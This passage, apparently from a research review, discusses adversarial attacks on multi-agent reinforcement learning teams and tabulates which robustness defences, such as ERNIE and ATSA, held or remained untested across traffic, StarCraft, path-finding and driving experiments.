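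In the main comparison, the joint attack could use both the observation and action budgets, while each single attack had only one. Some of the joint attack's advantage therefore comes from its larger total budget. When the researchers fixed a total budget and divided it between observations and actions, no joint attack with a smaller total did more harm than an observation attack with a larger total.

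None of the defended teams trained with a smoothness penalty. Such a penalty might weaken the first stage of the attack, but it could not limit the second, because the attacker changes the action after the policy has chosen it. A team facing this attack also needs teammates that can recover from a bad action, or a way to check actions before they take effect.

### Where the defences held

No study here isolates an input-gradient penalty in a team. The table also includes the path-finding and QMIX experiments.

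| Condition | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random observation noise in traffic, particle games and drones | ERNIE | Held, although much of the traffic lead with COMA already existed without noise |
| Trained traffic agents copied to larger networks | ERNIE | Held with QCOMBO, failed with COMA |
| One traffic agent's actions occasionally altered | ERNIE's joint-action penalty | Held |
| FGSM on one StarCraft agent per step | ERNIE | Small gain, no better than training with noise |
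| FGSM and learned attacks on every StarCraft agent | Ranking penalty with FGSM training | Held under attack, but failed on clean observations on one of four maps |
| PGD on four path-finding robots | Consistency penalties with attacked training data | Held better than no defence, with no test of the penalties alone |
| Gradient attack on car cameras | Consistency penalty with risk constraints | Held, according to Wang and colleagues, as a combined method |
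| Observation perturbations in StarCraft II and driving | ATSA, a learned adversary | Held, according to Zhou and colleagues |
| Joint attack on observations and actions | PA-AD, ATLA and M3DDPG | Lost up to 7% of reward under a weak attack |
| Joint attack on observations and actions | Any smoothness penalty | Not tested |
| Learned attack on observations | ERNIE compared with an equally tuned undefended team | Not tested |
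| Recovery after an attack stops | ERNIE compared with an equally tuned undefended team | Not tested |
| Any observation attack on a team | Input-gradient penalty alone | Not tested |
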